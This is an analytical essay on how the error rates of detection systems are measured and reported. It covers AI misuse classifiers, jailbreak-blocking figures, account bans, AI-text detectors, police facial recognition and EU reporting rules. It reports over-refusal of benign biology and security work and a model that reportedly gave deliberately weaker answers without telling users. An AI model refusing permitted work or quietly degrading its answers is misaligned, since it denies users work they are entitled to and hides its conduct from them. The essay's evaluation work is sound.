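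The mildest result of a flag is a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. At OpenAI, accounts that reach a certain level of risk may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, and the company may then restrict, suspend or ban them. Some flags reach the police. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC about child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, of which 2,018 began with a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. A wrongly flagged user may lose a few minutes or face a criminal investigation, so no single error rate is acceptable for all of these outcomes.

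### Refusals on traffic that nobody has labelled

Anthropic reported that the 2025 classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. According to NeuronFeed, the sample was 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to 19 extra refusals. It was not statistically significant. The newer system refused 0.05% of queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's web page describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer system, calls its measure the refusal rate on production traffic, meaning whatever customers typed. Unless someone has sorted that traffic into harmless and harmful queries, the refusal rate includes correct refusals. It is therefore an upper limit on the per-scan error rate, and a close one if misuse is rare, but it gives almost no information about the per-alert error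 rate.

If a classifier flags 0.05% of a million conversations, it produces 500 flags. If ten of the million conversations are real attempts at misuse and the classifier catches 90% of them, nine flags are right and 491, or 98%, are wrong. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on the number of real attempts.

| Real cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
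| 1 | 1 | 499 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 82% |
| 400 | 360 | 140 | 28% |

Reviewers could find out which row is closest by reading a few hundred randomly chosen flagged conversations, provided they can recognise misuse.

Anthropic also says that the newer system refuses 87% less often than the original. That figure matches a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. If the company calculated it that way, the comparison is shaky, because the sample behind the 0.38% could not rule out that the original classifiers caused no extra refusals.

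### Tests with known answers

A strict false positive rate requires questions that somebody has already judged harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used chemistry questions from two standard exams for AI models. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which covers the subject at PhD level. Larger versions of the classifier made fewer mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough in chemistry to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones.

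Anthropic measured recall on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its safety training. In automated tests, 86% of them succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The company has described this both as refusing over 95% of attempts and as blocking 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. These fractions (95.6% and 94.9%) have different denominators but are nearly equal because Claude alone stopped only 14% of attempts.

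OpenAI's monitor for two 2025 models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. This is also a recall figure, so it doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the monitor would block.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured both kinds of error for GPT-6 Astra. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%, so refusals of benign requests rose almost fivefold, from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's own test of the model's biology refusals, which leaves out the monitors, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The share of benign prompts that the model handled without refusing too much fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI calls this "a slight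 regression", though needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

None of these percentages measures the error rate in everyday use, because the testers chose the questions. OpenAI tests its monitor on borderline conversations, cases its investigators have found, and artificial examples. Misuse is much rarer in ordinary traffic than in these tests.

Testers must also decide how to count a model's refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences, but also 38% of the harmless ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 76% and 7%. Counting these refusals as detections, instead of excluding them from the calculation, raises the share of toxins detected about tenfold, but it also lets a model score well by refusing anything that resembles biology.

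### Three hundred conversations a year

A false alarm rate per conversation does not account for how many times the classifier checks the same person. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who has 300 conversations in a year has a chance of 1 − 0.9995^300, or about 14%, of at least one false flag that year. This assumes that errors are independent and that every conversation carries the same risk, whoever is typing.

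The chemistry results suggest that false flags are not spread evenly across users. Someone who asked ten questions like those in GPQA could expect two or three false flags, while a person planning a holiday might never see one. Suppose a million people have 300 conversations each, and 1% of them are specialists in fields such as virology or computer security. In the table, the total stays at 150,000 false flags a year, and only the split between specialists and everyone else changes.

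| Who receives the false flags | Chance that a non-specialist gets at least one | False flags per specialist | Users with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 14% | 0.15 | 14% |
| Half go to the specialists, half to everyone equally | 7% | 7.6 | 8% |
| All go to the specialists | 0% | 15 | 1% |

An operator could truthfully report that 99% of users in the bottom row never had a false flag, even though the other 10,000 would each have one every three and a half weeks.

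Clustering matters even more if the company acts on repeated flags. If mistakes were independent, a rule that suspends any account with three flags in a year would wrongly suspend about one user in 2,000, or 500 people out of the million. If all the mistakes fell on the specialists, it would suspend practically all 10,000 of them. Three flags are strong evidence against a user only if they are independent, and repeated flags on the same kind of harmless question add little evidence beyond the first.

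### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and users were to be told when this happened. Anthropic said at the launch that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

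A session can contain one request or hundreds. If sessions averaged 50 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports much higher rates from two testing firms. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The 5%, 8% and nearly 100% figures can all be right, because few sessions in general traffic touch those subjects. The cloud storage company Box writes in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* that "security teams are not a representative sample of sessions".

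Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, complained to CSO that the system had diverted routine work such as responding to break-ins and basic forensics. Mike Famulare, who models diseases for the Gates Foundation, filed a public bug report, which The Executive Brief covered in *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The headline misstates Anthropic's 5% figure, which was the share of sessions in which anything set off a classifier, not the share in which a greeting did.

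Complaints extended beyond Anthropic and Fable 5. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, said of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". In a thread on OpenAI's user forum called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher wrote that GPT-6 Astra paused for an extra check on every turn of a conversation and occasionally blocked completely benign requests.

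Such complaints are evidence of where the mistakes fall but not of how common they are, since satisfied biologists have no reason to post. Users also can't complain about a mistake they don't notice. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page safety document, which disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. A user who gets a deliberately poor answer without being told will probably blame the model, and the false flag won't appear in any complaint or appeal.

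In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the outside tester seconds0 took a more systematic approach, giving Fable 5 harmless exam questions, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and measuring the share that the classifier blocked. The denominator is sound because every question is known to be harmless. But seconds0 warns that the company can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the time of testing.

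### What the improvements measured

Anthropic soon loosened the safeguards, and in August its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% as the reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described it as the reduction in interventions on medical or biology questions. The difference matters to working biologists because Anthropic still diverts requests about research and development in the life sciences, so someone who asks only those may have seen no improvement.

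The company made a similar slip with cybersecurity. It says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 "block 60% fewer false positives", and also that programmers can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The two claims match only if nearly all earlier interventions were false positives, or if correct ones fell just as steeply. Part of the decline came from Anthropic's decision to let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, which the classifier was correct to flag under the old rules. Such a change reduces interventions but does not necessarily make the classifier more accurate. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5 even after the update.

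Anthropic judges the content of a request rather than the person making it, so its rules determine which blocked requests count as false positives. It blocks clearly harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve good or bad ends, and counts neither as a false positive. It does count requests in what it calls a safety margin, which are very likely benign but close enough to prohibited content that the classifier blocks them anyway.

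Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 biology requests. One comes from someone who means harm, 299 are dual-use requests from honest scientists, and 700 are harmless questions close to what the company's rules prohibit. The rules prohibit only the first 300, so 70% of the flags are wrong by that standard, but 99.9% are wrong if a correct flag requires a user who means harm. The German police faced a similar difference when they received pictures that were correctly matched but legal in Germany.

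A user's intentions are hard to establish even afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions, and that a person can spread a harmful project over dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A reviewer who sees only one of those tasks may mark a correct flag as a false positive.

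### Why a developer might accept 98% wrong flags

Anthropic defends starting with broad blocking by arguing that missing one malicious user could be catastrophic. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it applied its strong biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

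These classifiers can be worth using despite their false flags. When about 98% of flags are wrong, each correct flag comes with about 55 false ones. If a false flag wastes ten minutes, each correct flag takes about nine hours of other people's time, which is tiny compared with even a small chance of preventing an epidemic.

This calculation depends on how much good a correct flag does and how much harm a false flag does to specialists, and both are much less certain than the error rate. A correct flag may prevent little, because most people who ask an AI model for help with a weapon would presumably fail anyway, and a determined person may find the information elsewhere. A false flag can set a specialist back by far more than ten minutes. Anthropic writes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. If the blocked work includes vaccines, or repairs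 to vulnerable software, the safeguards also delay some defences against the disasters they are meant to prevent. The case for accepting many false flags is therefore strongest when a model is new and poorly understood, and it weakens the longer the same specialists stay shut out.

It is also much stronger for a fallback than for a ban. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in fields where people can use the same knowledge to attack or defend. In a post of 1 September 2026 quoted by Kelly, it had also warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

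Both companies try to reduce the burden of false flags by vetting specialists and giving them looser settings. Anthropic runs a verification programme for security professionals whose work its classifiers interrupt, and a separate one for life scientists. These programmes improve the error rates by changing which users are subject to the standard settings. If the specialists in the earlier example received all 150,000 false flags and the company verified half of those specialists, the number would drop to 75,000, even if the classifier for everyone else stayed the same. The remaining false flags would fall on unverified specialists. The diabetes researcher on OpenAI's forum said that scientists in small university labs often pay for a personal account and cannot get the access that large organisations have.

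### Banned accounts

Companies also publish counts of the accounts they close. Anthropic has reported its bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table adds two rates to Anthropic's counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals ÷ appeals | Reversals ÷ bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
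| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Two groups of critics used the figures for late 2025 differently. No AI Lockout, a users' campaign, divided the 1,700 reversals by the number of appeals and got 3.3%. The Anthropic Verdict, an anonymous website, divided them by the number of bans and pointed out that 99.88% of banned accounts were not restored. A defender of the company could use the same division to argue that only 0.12% of its bans were wrong. Both arguments are possible because nobody knows whether the people who did not appeal were treated fairly.

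As with removed posts, people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 230 a day. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number was 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well between the two.

The number of bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. The extra bans may have caught many ordinary users, because the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed (3.5% against 3.6%) and people running fake accounts would presumably not appeal. Fake accounts could still explain part of the rise in bans, since Anthropic says that people who copy its models' abilities use thousands of them. The company may also have become more willing to reverse its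 bans, which would raise the success rate of appeals.

None of these rates describes the misuse classifiers alone, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it does not serve or for breaking its terms of service. Calculating an error rate for the classifiers would require the bans, appeals and reversals broken down by reason.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Universities also use classifiers to detect AI-written text. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, introduced one in 2023 and claimed that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents. Vanderbilt University had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. It calculated that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged, and it switched the detector off.

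Turnitin's 1% is a false positive rate, so its denominator is the number of papers written by people. Vanderbilt's estimate is reasonable because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so students must have written nearly all of the 75,000 papers themselves. The share of AI-written papers has surely grown since then. The table uses the same 1% rate and assumes, for illustration, that the detector finds 80% of AI-written papers.

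| Share of the 75,000 papers written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 743 | 55% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 675 | 10% |
| One third | 20,000 | 500 | 2% |

Widespread cheating makes each flag more reliable, the opposite of the weapons case. But the number of honest students accused falls only from 743 to 500, and a 2% chance that a flag is wrong is still high for a finding that could end a student's studies. Over a degree with 40 papers, an honest student would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. If the detector reacts to a writing style, it will flag the same students repeatedly, and a disciplinary panel may treat the repeated flags as proof.

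A teacher also has no easy way to confirm a flag. A finished essay contains no record of who wrote it, and a student asked to prove authorship can offer little more than drafts and notes.

Watermarks could make the test more reliable. To comply with the EU's AI Act, Anthropic now adds an invisible statistical pattern to the text that its newest models write, starting with those it released after 2 August 2026. It is giving eligible organisations, including educational ones, a tool that estimates how likely it is that Claude helped to write a text. The false positive rate is unusually easy to measure, because nothing written before that date can contain the watermark, and testers can run as many old essays through the tool as they like. However, the tool cannot recognise text from older Claude models or from other companies' models, which lowers its recall. A student who used Claude only to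 correct the grammar may also get the same result as one who had it write the whole essay.

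## What a published error rate must contain

Because Vanderbilt knew how many papers it had submitted to Turnitin, it could use the company's 1% false positive rate to estimate how many students would be wrongly accused. Most readers of a published error rate have only the information the operator publishes with it. Police guidance, an international testing standard and several EU laws now specify what operators must measure or report, but they differ on which denominator to use.

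### A limit that a poor system can meet

In most scenarios, the College of Policing expects false alerts to stay at or below 0.1% of the people who pass the cameras. The Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces in the year to September 2025, so that limit would have allowed 3,147 false alerts alongside the 2,067 correct ones. The force had only ten, but it could have met the limit with 60% of its alerts wrong. Essex Police's cameras find fewer wanted people per face scanned, so it could have met the limit with 86% of its alerts wrong.

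In March 2022 the College based its 0.1% figure on "operational experience to date". That presumably included the London trials of 2018 and 2019, for which the Metropolitan Police gave an error rate of 0.1% although most alerts were wrong. For fewer than one in ten of its alerts to be wrong in 2025, the force could have allowed at most about 230 false alerts, or 0.007% of the faces scanned. That limit is about 14 times stricter than the guidance.

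A limit on the per-alert rate alone would have the opposite weakness. If police had to keep wrong alerts below one in ten, a force with 90,000 correct alerts could still flag almost 10,000 innocent people, while the British Transport Police would have broken that limit with a single mistake in 330,000 faces. A sensible rule would limit both how many innocent people the system flags and how often its alerts are wrong.

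The guidance also understates the effect of long watchlists. The College says the number of false alerts depends greatly on the size of the crowd and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the list. But if false alerts grow in proportion to the list, as the National Physical Laboratory assumes, doubling the list adds as many false alerts as doubling the crowd. The College tells forces to report recall and the false alert rate to the senior officer responsible for the system, but its page on metrics doesn't require them to publish either.

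### Recall and the per-scan rate

Essex Police argued in May 2026 that accuracy "cannot be explained by a single figure" and that the internationally accepted measures are recall and the false positive identification rate. The force is right about the international standard. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), which covers face, fingerprint and similar systems, discourages single summary figures. Testers who follow it must report the share of searches for listed people that miss them and the share of searches for unlisted people that return somebody. They must also report the length of the list and the results across the thresholds they tested.

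NIST reports its face recognition evaluations in much the same way, giving the share of people missed at a fixed false positive rate. Its *IARPA N2N (Sequestered)*, which covers a fingerprint algorithm, has the same layout. These tests use the strict false positive rate, not the College's.

A laboratory test can reasonably leave out the per-alert error rate, because that rate depends on how many listed people take part, which the testers decide. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight software, a threshold of 55 produced about 3,560 correct alerts and seven false ones, a per-alert error rate of 0.2%. On a street where one passer-by in 1,000 was on the same list, about two-thirds of the alerts would be wrong.

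A police force that uses the software on real streets has no such excuse. ISO/IEC distinguishes tests of software from evaluations of a system in operation, and notes that reliable operational error rates require some knowledge of people's true identities. Essex Police knows these for most of its alerts because officers check them. Only one of its first 61 alerts was false, so the force left out a figure that would have helped its case.

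The standard also covers two things that police reports usually omit. Testers should declare whether they count false matches between siblings or between parents and children, the kind of mistake that led officers to stop Shaun Thompson. They must also estimate the uncertainty of their results, though they don't have to publish the estimate. The National Physical Laboratory did publish it, reporting a false positive rate of 0.17% at threshold 55 with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

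### Three European rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) requires companies that scan private messages to calculate their error rate as the number of flagged items that human reviewers reject, divided by all flagged items. They must calculate it separately for known images, new images and grooming. They must also report how many files they scanned, so a reader could work out both the per-alert and the per-scan error rate for images.

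The formula works only if reviewers check every flag. Suppose a company flags 10,000 images, and its reviewers check 1,000 of the flags and reject 100. The official error rate is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%, although reviewers rejected 10% of the flags they checked. The form has a separate field for the number reviewed, so a reader could correct the rate if the company chose the sample at random.

For grooming, companies report the text they scan in bytes and the alerts in user accounts, so a per-scan rate is meaningless. They count both the accounts flagged for soliciting a child and those flagged for being solicited, so one conversation can add two accounts to the total. The reporting form has no field for abuse that the software missed.

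The five companies told the European Commission that they had not used the form for 2023 or 2024 because it became available only towards the end of the reporting period. Whether the next reports will be comparable is still unclear.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the templates for social media platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act. Platforms must give the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system. The instructions contain no formulas and refer to the three measures "for automatically removed content", which cannot be meant literally. Among removed posts alone, accuracy is the same as precision, and recall is always 100% because the posts that the software missed are not in the sample.

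The templates also don't specify which posts platforms should test their software on. The three published figures are enough to work out how common violations were in the test, if all three come from the same posts:

share of posts that break the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall × (2 − 1 ÷ precision))

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures in the first three columns below from the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The last column gives the result of the formula.

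| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

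If 1.1% of posts broke the rules, software that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's 98.9% accuracy. Of a million posts, about 10,800 broke the rules and YouTube's software found 16. That is so few that YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way, but readers can't check because the templates don't define recall.

TikTok's precision is much higher than YouTube's, but 96% of the posts in TikTok's sample broke the rules, so software that flagged everything would have had a precision of 96%. Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall cannot describe the same posts, because a system with that precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least about 89%. The company may have averaged several systems. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against formal rules before publication, which could have caught this contradiction.

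The accuracy duty in the EU's AI Act is the loosest of the three. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" without naming a metric or a limit. The Commission has told the standards bodies that accuracy here means the ability to do the intended task, not the statistic called accuracy. Providers choose their own metrics, justify the choice in their technical documentation, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Most providers may assess their own compliance. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

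Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a phone app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always reported healthy skin could be about as accurate. Standards bodies are still drafting the relevant standard, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect to cover how to choose and measure metrics but to leave the acceptable error rate to providers. A provider that justified its error rate only by calling 99.8% accuracy high might therefore go unchallenged until a regulator checked the base rate.

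### What medical journals ask for

Medicine has had the same problem for longer. Under STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests revised in 2015, researchers can choose which error rates to calculate, but they should publish the full table of test results against final diagnoses and the margin of error for each rate. They should also report how many patients dropped out at each stage, how they handled unclear results, and whether the doctors who made the final diagnosis knew the test result. This last item matters just as much when a human reviewer has already seen the machine's alert.

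The table lists the rates that a reader could calculate from a report that followed each set of rules.

| Rules | Per-scan error rate | Per-alert error rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| College of Policing guidance | Yes | Not among its metrics | Yes, from planted staff |
| ISO/IEC standard | Yes, among unlisted people | Only with a base rate from elsewhere | Yes |
| EU form for message scanning | For files, but not for grooming | Yes, if reviewers check every flag | No |
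| EU templates for platforms | Only by working backwards | Yes, on posts that the platform chooses | Yes, on posts that the platform chooses |
| EU AI Act | If the provider chooses it | If the provider chooses it | If the provider chooses it |
| STARD checklist | Yes | Yes, at the study's base rate | Yes |

STARD comes closest to what is needed in disputes over detection systems, because it requires researchers to publish the counts. Its weakness is that the base rate in a study can differ greatly from the base rate where the test is used. Half the patients in a study may be ill, while only one in 1,000 people screened with the same test may be.

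### A minimum report

The report should begin with the number of scans and alerts, because readers can calculate either side's error rate from those counts but can't recover the counts from a rate. It should divide the alerts into confirmed, refuted and unresolved. The Metropolitan Police has counted unresolved alerts as errors in one period and as successes in another, and in New York most alerts were unresolved. Readers also need to know who confirmed an alert and how, since an officer's approval on a screen is weaker evidence of a match than an identity document.

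The counts depend on the unit of counting, the threshold and, for searches against a list, the length of that list. Advice given to Essex Police shows why the length matters. According to the force, the police chief scientific adviser said that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would gain 1.7% in identifications, which was "not necessarily worth" 0.23% more false alarms. The 0.23% appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 images. On the force's usual list of about 2,000, the increase would be about 0.003%, or between two and three extra false alerts per 100,000 faces, so the 0.23% would overstate the increase on the street by a factor of 90. The advice still holds, because at the force's past rate of correct alerts the change would find only about one more wanted person per 300,000 faces.

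Recall has to be measured with planted test cases. Dividing the number of correct alerts by recall gives the rough number of targets, and from that an estimate of the base rate. The operator can then forecast the per-alert error rate for places where targets are more or less common.

Finally, the report needs counts by group for scans as well as alerts, and it should state what happened after each alert. A false alert may wrongly log a person on the watchlist as present, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, and so harm someone who was never there. The report should therefore record whether police corrected the log.

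Suppose a force uses facial recognition in a town centre for 20 days. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Unit of counting | One pass by one person, with duplicates from different cameras merged |
| Scans | 200,000 |
| Watchlist and threshold | 10,000 names; 60 on the supplier's scale throughout |
| Alerts | 150 |
| Confirmed | 110, by identity document or police record |
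| Refuted | 10, by the same means |
| Unresolved | 30, of which officers rejected 20 on the screen and lost 10 people in the crowd |
| Recall | 88%, from 440 alerts in 500 passes by 50 planted staff, left out of the counts above |
| After a correct alert | 50 arrests; 60 people checked and released |
| After a refuted alert | Nine people released within ten minutes, one held for two hours; all ten false sightings deleted from the log |
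| Group A | 120,000 scans; 4 refuted alerts and 8 rejected on the screen |
| Group B | 80,000 scans; 6 refuted alerts and 12 rejected on the screen |

A campaigner could report a per-alert error rate of 27% by counting every unresolved alert as wrong, while the force could report 7% by counting them all as right. The officers were probably right about the 20 alerts they rejected, and the ten people lost in the crowd were probably correct matches. On those assumptions, 30 alerts were wrong, or 20%, with a margin of error from about 14% to 27%. The per-scan rate is 0.015%, well within the College's limit.

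The margin of error for recall should allow for the same people walking past repeatedly. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the standard error for recall was 0.9 percentage points, almost twice what it would have been if all the passes had been independent, because software that misses someone once is likely to miss them again. If the variation between people were similar here, the range for recall with 50 staff would be 83% to 93%.

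With 120 correct alerts and 88% recall, about 136 listed people walked past the cameras, which missed 16 of them. The base rate was therefore about one in 1,470. The force can now publish the results the same settings would probably produce elsewhere.

| Listed people in the crowd | False alerts per 100,000 scans | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 15 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,470 (this deployment) | 15 | 20% |
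| 1 in 5,000 | 15 | 46% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 15 | 77% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 94% |

If the force planned to move the cameras to a quiet suburb, councillors could see that most alerts there might be wrong and ask for a higher threshold or a different list.

Unresolved alerts matter for fairness too. Group B made up 40% of the scans but six of the ten refuted alerts, which would happen by chance about one time in six. When the alerts that officers rejected on the screen are included, it accounted for 18 of 30, which would happen by chance only about one time in 50. A force that published only its refuted alerts could honestly report no significant difference between the groups.

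Operators of other systems could fill in the same entries with different tests. A gunshot company can fire blanks and set off fireworks without warning its reviewers. A messaging company can send harmless test files whose hashes it has added to the list. An AI company can mix scripted attempts at misuse into ordinary traffic. Operators with millions of alerts cannot confirm each one, but they can have people check a random sample, as Meta does. When nobody knows the right answers in advance, as with new abuse images, the operator could at least publish its confirmation method before it starts, which is roughly Wilde's proposal.

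### Objections to publishing

Operators who do not know the base rate can still forecast the per-alert rate as a range. For example, an AI company that cannot tell whether one conversation in 10,000 or one in a million is a real attempt at misuse can publish the per-alert rate for both. If the two rates are 50% and 99%, readers will know how uncertain the company is about its own flags.

Deleted data is a harder problem. Oswald and colleagues point out that because police do not keep their watchlists, nobody can later assess whether the cameras missed anyone. Even with the lists, an auditor would need footage of everyone who triggered no alert, which police have good privacy reasons to delete. Police can measure misses without this footage by using planted staff. To document the list's composition, the force could record a few totals before deletion, such as how many people it listed for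 each reason, how many belonged to each group, and how many had a known connection to the area. Essex Police justifies its lack of demographic data on watchlists by arguing that crime data and intelligence determine who goes on them, but a list compiled that way could still make mistakes more likely for one group.

An error rate based on few errors is imprecise. ISO/IEC's rule of thumb is that it takes at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one, and at least 11 to be within 50%. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts, too few for either. At its 2025 false alert rate, the force would need to scan over nine million faces, about three years' worth, to record 30.

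These problems don't justify withholding the numbers. "One alert, which was false" is harder to misread than "100% wrong" or "0.0003%". Forces that use the same software at the same threshold could also pool their counts. Publishing counts by group is riskier, because a single false alert in a small town might identify the person, but a force could publish them once a year for all its deployments combined.

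The report seems unlikely to help offenders evade facial recognition. Essex Police already publishes its threshold, and a wanted man cannot do much with the knowledge that it is 55, although he might avoid the cameras if he knew where they would be. Attackers who target AI models can rewrite a prompt and try again as often as they like, and they could use a breakdown of recall by type of attack to decide where to start. An AI company could therefore publish overall counts and show the breakdown only to an auditor. That auditor would need the power to act on what it finds, and Oswald and colleagues argue that British policing still lacks an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

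Some entries cost much more than others. Most of the counts already exist, and the Metropolitan Police publishes many of them for every deployment. Planted tests are expensive, but one good test can serve several suppliers. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, reused its 2022 footage to test the Corsight software.

A school that buys a detector of AI-written essays could never afford to measure its recall and false positive rate. The seller would have to do that, while the school counted its own flags, appeals and findings. The AI Act already divides the work in roughly this way for high-risk systems. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, providers must write instructions for the organisations that use their systems, and those organisations must monitor how well the systems perform.
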